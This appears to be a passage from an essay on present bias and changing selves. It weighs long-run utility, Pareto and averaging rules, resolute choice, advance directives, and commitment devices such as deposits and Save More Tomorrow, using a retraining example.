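In ratings that Bartels and Rips collected, students thought that the fictional characters would be 83 to 88 per cent connected to their present selves after five years. If concern fell in the same proportion, that would justify a discount rate of roughly 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year. In the study with equal periods, however, students discounted money by about 16 per cent a year over the first seven years, so a payment in five years counted for about 42 per cent of its amount.

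The gap between connectedness and discounting remains over longer periods. Even with one upheaval, the characters' connectedness fell to between 32 and 47 per cent after 35 years, a decline of 2 to 3 per cent a year. The students discounted money over the same period by an average of about 10 per cent a year, which leaves under 3 per cent of its value. Some of this discounting reflects interest, inflation and expected wealth. Nobody knows whether a connectedness rating of 85 out of 100 should mean a weight of 0.85.

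Connectedness and the value of later money both decline over decades, but measured discounting is far steeper than the measured decline in connectedness at both distances, especially in the first few years. If a person discounted at the rate implied by the five-year connectedness ratings, they would accept the retraining course whether it started now or in five years, so weaker connection alone would not explain why someone accepts only the later place.

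## Which self's preference should decide

Suppose someone plans in 2030 to retrain in 2035, but no longer wants to when 2035 comes. We usually settle disputes about a person's life by letting that person decide, but here the same person is on both sides. Which preference should decide may depend on whether the burden of retraining is just closer now or the person has also stopped caring about the career.

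### When only the distance has changed

The quasi-hyperbolic person with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.97 values the 2035 place at +0.99 in 2030 and at −1.85 in 2035, although its cost and benefit have not changed.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, recommend judging such choices by "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. This values the course as the person would at a time when none of it was immediate. By this standard, the course is worth +1.64 in 2035, so the person should go. Ericson and Laibson report the usual defence of this standard, that long-run preferences are the ones that persist.

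The same standard also counts against the plan to wait. With β set to 1, starting in 2030 is worth +1.64 and starting in 2035 only +1.41, so the person should enrol today.

The hyperbolic person has no single long-run view, because their discount rate keeps falling as outcomes get further away. Suppose the benefit were 11 units instead of 12. From five years away, the second year counts for 0.9 times as much as the first, and the course is worth about −0.1, measured in units of the year it starts. From thirty years away, the ratio is 0.97 and the course is worth +0.69. Anyone who wants to follow this person's long-run view must therefore choose how far in advance to evaluate the course.

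Economists earlier used the Pareto criterion, which treats each self as a separate person. Under it, one option is better than another only if at least one self prefers it and none objects. The selves of 2030 to 2034 want the quasi-hyperbolic person to retrain, but the 2035 self does not, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other. Ericson and Laibson describe a related proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who never overrule a choice and so sometimes cannot say which option is better.

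The Pareto criterion can still identify clear waste. In the example of the four Saturdays, the naive person puts off a report until they have to miss a film worth 13 units, when writing it on the first Saturday would have meant missing one worth 3. All four selves would prefer to have written it on the first Saturday. The first self counts future losses at half, and half of 13 is still more than 3, while the later selves would be glad to have the report behind them. But the criterion cannot rank the first and second Saturdays, because the first self would rather wait and the second would rather the report were already done.

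O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the two standards often lead to the same conclusion. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, warn that long-run utility can violate the Pareto principle. This cannot happen in a finite life, however, if the selves discount quasi-hyperbolically and ignore their past. Suppose every self finds one plan at least as good as another. The last self cares only about the final year, so the plan must be at least as good in that year. The self before it finds the plan at least as good over the last two years even though it gives the final year a reduced weight, so the same must hold when the final year has its full long-run weight. Repeating the argument back to the first year shows that the plan has at least as much long-run utility as the other.

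Peitler and Schlag propose a rule that always gives an answer. They rescale each self's preferences so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then add up the scores. With only two options, each self in effect casts one vote. The five selves from 2030 to 2034 vote for the course, the 2035 self votes against it, and the 2036 self, who gets the benefit after the cost is over, votes for it. The course wins by six to one. But if someone first heard of the course in 2035, only the 2035 and 2036 selves would vote, and they would tie. It is hard to see why having thought of a plan earlier should make it better.

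### The self who has to act

The person in 2035 might ask why an old preference should matter, a question Johanna Thoma examines in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). If being rational means serving one's own preferences well, the relevant preferences seem to be the ones a person has when they act. On that view, the person in 2035 should refuse the course.

Following this rule can leave someone worse off by their own preferences. In Thoma's example, someone on a coffee break most wants to watch one episode of a television series and then go back to work. They know that after one episode they will want a second, and they would rather watch none than two, so they watch none. Yet before, during and after the break, they would rather watch one episode than none.

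The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid such losses by assessing a person's whole way of deciding instead of each act. On his rule, people should carry out a resolution unless doing so leaves them worse off, by their present preferences, than if they had never made it. The viewer should therefore stop after one episode, but the rule does not help with retraining. By the person's preferences in 2035, attending is worth −1.85 and never having planned to attend is worth 0, so they may withdraw. They would have to attend only if making the plan had already brought them something worth at least 1.85, such as a grant they had spent.

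Thoma argues that Gauthier's rule fails even for the viewer. Gauthier designed it for cases like that of two farmers who can help each other with the harvest, where each farmer's preferences stay the same and so provide a fixed standard. The viewer's preferences change after the first episode, and the best way of deciding, judged by the new preferences, allows a second episode. Thoma suggests giving up the assumption that present preferences are always the standard. If a person's real aims have not changed and the temptation misrepresents them, the person has an ordinary reason to resist. We then have to find out which preference misrepresents those aims.

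Edward McClennen, another philosopher, defends resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one did well to adopt it, even if one would now prefer something else. The resolute person attends the course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains why many philosophers think this goes too far. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and the money arrives before they are due to drink it, whether or not they do. Someone who expects to change their mind cannot form the intention, so being resolute would make them rich. But McClennen and Gauthier must also say it is rational to drink the toxin when there is nothing left to gain.

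Michael Bratman makes the more limited claim that people have some reason to stick to a plan if nothing is wrong with it, and that they should consider how they will see it when it is complete. A person who refuses to retrain in 2035 will probably regret it in 2036. However, people tend to mind past burdens less than future ones, so in 2036 the person might be glad to have taken a course with a burden of 30 units simply because the work was over. Regret is a good guide only if the later self gives the burden its full weight, as they would if they compared 10 with 12.

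Richard Holton avoids asking people to act against their current judgement. He thinks people make resolutions because they expect temptation, and it is often rational not to reconsider when the temptation comes. The person who resolved in 2030 to retrain does not recalculate the course's value in 2035, so they never reach the figure of −1.85. They should reconsider if they fall ill or the industry collapses, but not because the first year now looks tiring, since they made the resolution to withstand that. Holton's account helps much less if someone has already reconsidered and now thinks refusing is best.

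Once the course has started, the difficulty changes, because missing one evening class makes almost no difference but missing most of them means failing. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the student need not follow a plan that fixes which evenings to attend and only has to go often enough, although on any given evening it might be better to stay at home.

### Why the distant view can be wrong

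The long-run view is attractive partly because the 2030 self is deciding about a year of work that the 2035 self will have to do. In 2030 the person gives up nothing immediately, so they can compare their 2035 and 2036 selves almost impartially, with only the 3 per cent discount favouring the earlier one. The 2035 self has a stake in the answer because they gain by refusing.

But someone with no stake may be careless. A manager who volunteers other people for weekend work is impartial between them but may still underestimate how tired they will be. Similarly, if the burden of the course will be 15 units and the person in 2030 expects it to be 10, the reluctance they feel in 2035 is better evidence than their plan.

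Whether to trust the long-run view therefore depends on what the two selves disagree about. If they agree on the size of the benefits and drawbacks, and differ only because one gives extra weight to the present, the case for the long-run view is strong. If they disagree about how bad the first year will be, the 2035 self probably knows more about how hard it will be. Neither has experienced the benefit, so both should ask people who have finished the course.

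Bernheim objects that the quasi-hyperbolic model cannot show which preference is mistaken. The same behaviour could mean that people are happiest living in the moment but think too abstractly when they plan. He suspects that some economists favour the long-run standard because they are successful workaholics, and notes that people on their deathbeds rarely wish they had spent more time at the office. Similarly, Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused" rather than "present-biased" because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake.

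Some immediate choices look mistaken for reasons unrelated to the model. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt the way the brain predicts rewards, so that seeing something associated with a drug makes people overestimate how much they will enjoy it. This is a good reason to give less weight to what an addict wants at that moment, but not to overrule everyone who would rather have a quiet evening than a better job.

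### When the later self will value different things

None of these standards was designed for a person whose values change. Someone who no longer cares about the career in 2035 will refuse the course whatever their discount rate, even though their 2030 self wanted them to take it.

The best-known example is Parfit's case of the nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, which Beck (1989) quotes in full in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her to regard any later self without his ideals as someone else. In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may see herself as bound to the young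 man, who no longer exists to release her.

Beck objects that this use of the idea is one-sided. If a promise by one self cannot bind another, the young man had no right to give away land that his middle-aged self would inherit. His wife has changed too, so her younger self's promise may not bind her. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many memories and traits, so he may still have some right to release her. Beck adds that the document requires the consent of a wife, and if the young man has in effect died, she is now a widow.

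The example may also seem convincing because we sympathise with the peasants. If a selfish young heir made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he became generous at fifty, few people would want her to hold him to that promise. Our judgement about the nobleman may therefore depend largely on which of his values are better, in which case it gives little support to a general rule that the earlier self should win.

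L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Through some experiences, such as having a first child, people learn things they could not have known beforehand and also come to care about different things. They therefore cannot judge the outcome by imagining it, and they do not know which self's values to use. Paul suggests asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. This gives them a way to choose, but curiosity is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of misery, and they can at least estimate that risk from other people's experience.

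Asking the later self for approval does not settle which self's preference should decide, because the choice can shape the values by which the later self judges it. Pettigrew discusses a concern that Cass Sunstein and Paul raised about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people towards one of them. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values. Similarly, a person who has a child may be glad they did, but would have been glad to remain childless if they hadn't.

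### Averaging the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that people should rely on their present beliefs about what will happen but evaluate the outcomes with a weighted average of their past, present and future utilities. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that he wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. He suggests that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

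Without discounting, if the person's present self values the benefit of retraining at 12 units, their later self will value it at 6, and the later self has a weight of w, then the course is worth 2 − 6w. This is the earlier formula for a person unsure whether their values will change, with w in place of the probability p. The person should accept a binding place only if w is no more than one third. If the change is uncertain, the course is worth 2 − 6pw. With a 40 per cent chance of change and equal weights on the two selves, that is +0.8 units.

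The answer depends heavily on the weights, and there is no obvious way to choose them. If each self gives itself extra weight, the conflict returns. Suppose the person always gives their present values a weight of 0.7 and the other self's values 0.3. In 2030 the benefit is worth 10.2 units and they accept, but in 2035 it is worth only 7.8 and they refuse. If they weight both selves equally, the benefit is worth 9 units at both dates and they refuse each time. However, they must then give a self who does not yet exist as much say as the one who is choosing.

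Averaging also requires us to compare the selves' utilities. A person may speak more passionately about everything at 20 than at 50, so it is unclear whether 12 units at 20 mean the same as 12 units at 50. Peitler and Schlag's scale from 0 to 1 would make the selves comparable, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to each self.

Past values create a different problem, because some seem to matter now and others don't. Someone who wanted to be a train driver at six has no reason to take that into account at forty. But a pianist who practised for ten years may feel that they owe something to the younger self who did the work. A weighted average could give the child almost no weight and the young pianist some, but we would need a reason for the difference other than that it gives the answer we want.

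The average can also favour whichever option produces the most easily satisfied later self. If a pill would make someone delighted with any job, an average that gave their future self enough weight would favour taking it. Many people would refuse because they do not want to become that person. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values may change because of outside forces, for reasons within the person, or without any specific cause. Someone might reasonably give less weight to a value that a pill would produce than to one they would reach by reflection.

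### Advance directives

Doctors face this conflict when a patient has signed an advance directive, a document stating which treatments the person would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. Patients who can still decide can generally change their minds, so the present self prevails. The earlier self's instructions apply once the patient can no longer make decisions.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy to a medical student who visited her. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, while well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. He thought they should follow it, because it expressed her considered view of her life as a whole and she could no longer form such a view. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the doctors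 would be letting a contented patient die for the sake of concerns she no longer had. Dresser also doubted that healthy people know enough about dementia to decide in advance.

The more often people's wishes change, the more often advance directives will misrepresent the later self. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about their wishes more than once, and in most of them more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among older people without a serious illness, and decisions to refuse treatment were more stable than decisions to receive it. A directive is therefore usually a better guide than a guess, but a substantial minority of people will have changed their wishes.

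Some of these changes are temporary. Ditto, Jacobson and colleagues (2006), in *Context Changes Choices*, interviewed older people before a hospital stay, soon after it and again some months later. They wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after leaving hospital, but by the last interview their wishes had largely returned to the earlier level. A directive signed during recovery may therefore record a temporary preference, so it is worth asking the patient again later. But we cannot apply these studies to someone like Margo, because they follow people who can still say what they want.

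### Planning round a later self

A person who expects to be tempted can often change the arrangement instead of relying on willpower. Suppose the college requires a year's notice to withdraw. The quasi-hyperbolic person must then decide in 2034, when the whole course is still in the future and is worth +1.11, so they keep their place. They pay no penalty, and they still have four years to withdraw if their values change. The hyperbolic person would need slightly more than a year's notice, since the course is worth exactly zero to them a year ahead.

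In the Save More Tomorrow programme, designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees also decide to save before they have to give anything up. They agree to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay does not fall when the contributions rise, and they can leave at any time. *Save More Tomorrow* (2004) reports that 78 per cent of the employees offered the plan at the first company joined it, and that most of these stayed in through four pay rises. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay in 40 months. However, these employees had chosen to join, and 40 months is a small part of a working life.

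Later estimates of the long-run effect are much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American pension plans, including some that raised contributions automatically unless employees opted out. Once they accounted for how many people opt out, change jobs and withdraw their savings when they leave, they estimated that automatic increases raised saving by only about 0.3 per cent of income in the long run. People may be less committed to default increases than to a plan they choose to join, but the result shows that a large early rise in contributions need not lead to a large rise in retirement savings.

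People can also change how they think about each small decision. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested letting one act stand for many. If a student sees missing tonight's class as a sign that they will miss the rest, they have more reason to go than tonight's class alone provides. This method costs nothing, but it works only while the student believes that missing one class is such a sign.

### Deposits and binding contracts

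A commitment device removes a later option or makes it less attractive. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Most people use milder methods, such as a deposit that they lose if they break the plan.

Suppose the college takes a deposit in advance and returns it a year after the course begins, but only to students who attend. The quasi-hyperbolic person gives next year's utility a weight of 0.679, so the deposit must be worth at least 2.73 units to keep them on the course. If they know they are present-biased but expect a β of 0.8 instead of 0.7, they will think 0.89 units is enough. If they then choose a deposit of 1 unit, they will still withdraw in 2035 and lose both the deposit and the course.

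Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a deposit contract with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who accepted it paid into an account that earned no interest and took a urine test for nicotine after six months. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave the rest to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the contract accepted it, but smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months.

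If the whole effect came from the people who signed, the contract raised this small group's chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3/0.11). Most of them still failed the test and lost their money, as people would if they underestimated how much they needed to stake.

Few people buy commitment for its own sake. Ericson and Laibson report that businesses rarely sell it and that people in experiments are usually unwilling to pay anything for it. Those who turn it down may not expect to be tempted, or may fear that an emergency will make the contract harmful. But about a third of the Indian rickshaw drivers in an experiment by Frank Schilbach gave up around 10 per cent of their daily income so that they would receive certain payments only if they were sober.

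Many people may already get commitment from their jobs. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) gives workplace discipline as an example, because employees accept an employer's control over their time in return for a wage. Someone with deadlines and fixed hours may not need a separate contract to make them work. But they may have taken the job for the pay, so their choice of employer does not show that they wanted the discipline.

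Other apparent commitments are equally ambiguous. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a person who pays more for snacks in small packets may be trying to limit what they eat at home, or may wrongly expect not to want any more tomorrow. People who lock up their savings may do so only because such accounts pay more.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested whether accepting even an explicit commitment contract is evidence of self-awareness. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would cost them money if they did not exercise often enough, with no financial gain if they did. Many accepted, and the contracts made people exercise more. But about half of those who took a contract to visit the gym more often also took one to visit it less often. No single goal would explain both choices. Some people may have misunderstood the contracts or felt that they ought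 to accept.

Gym members who accepted commitment contracts were not clearly more present-biased than the others, or more aware of their bias. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their present bias, demand for the contracts fell. Augenblick and colleagues found a closer link between present bias and commitment in their experiment on work, so the relation may depend on the task. Still, the gym results weaken the case for treating a desire for commitment as proof that someone expects to be tempted. Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers cannot reliably distinguish time inconsistency from new information by combining people's decisions about commitment with observed changes of plan.

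Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering these contracts left people worse off on average, by the long-run standard. A person considering a deposit should therefore judge whether it will work by how often they have kept similar plans, not by their willingness to sign.

The size of the deposit also determines what happens if their values change. A deposit of 2.73 units is enough to keep the quasi-hyperbolic person on the course if they still value the career, but it would take 8.73 units if the benefit has fallen to 6. A deposit of 3 or 4 units would therefore keep them from giving in to temptation, but would let them leave, losing the deposit, if they no longer wanted the career.
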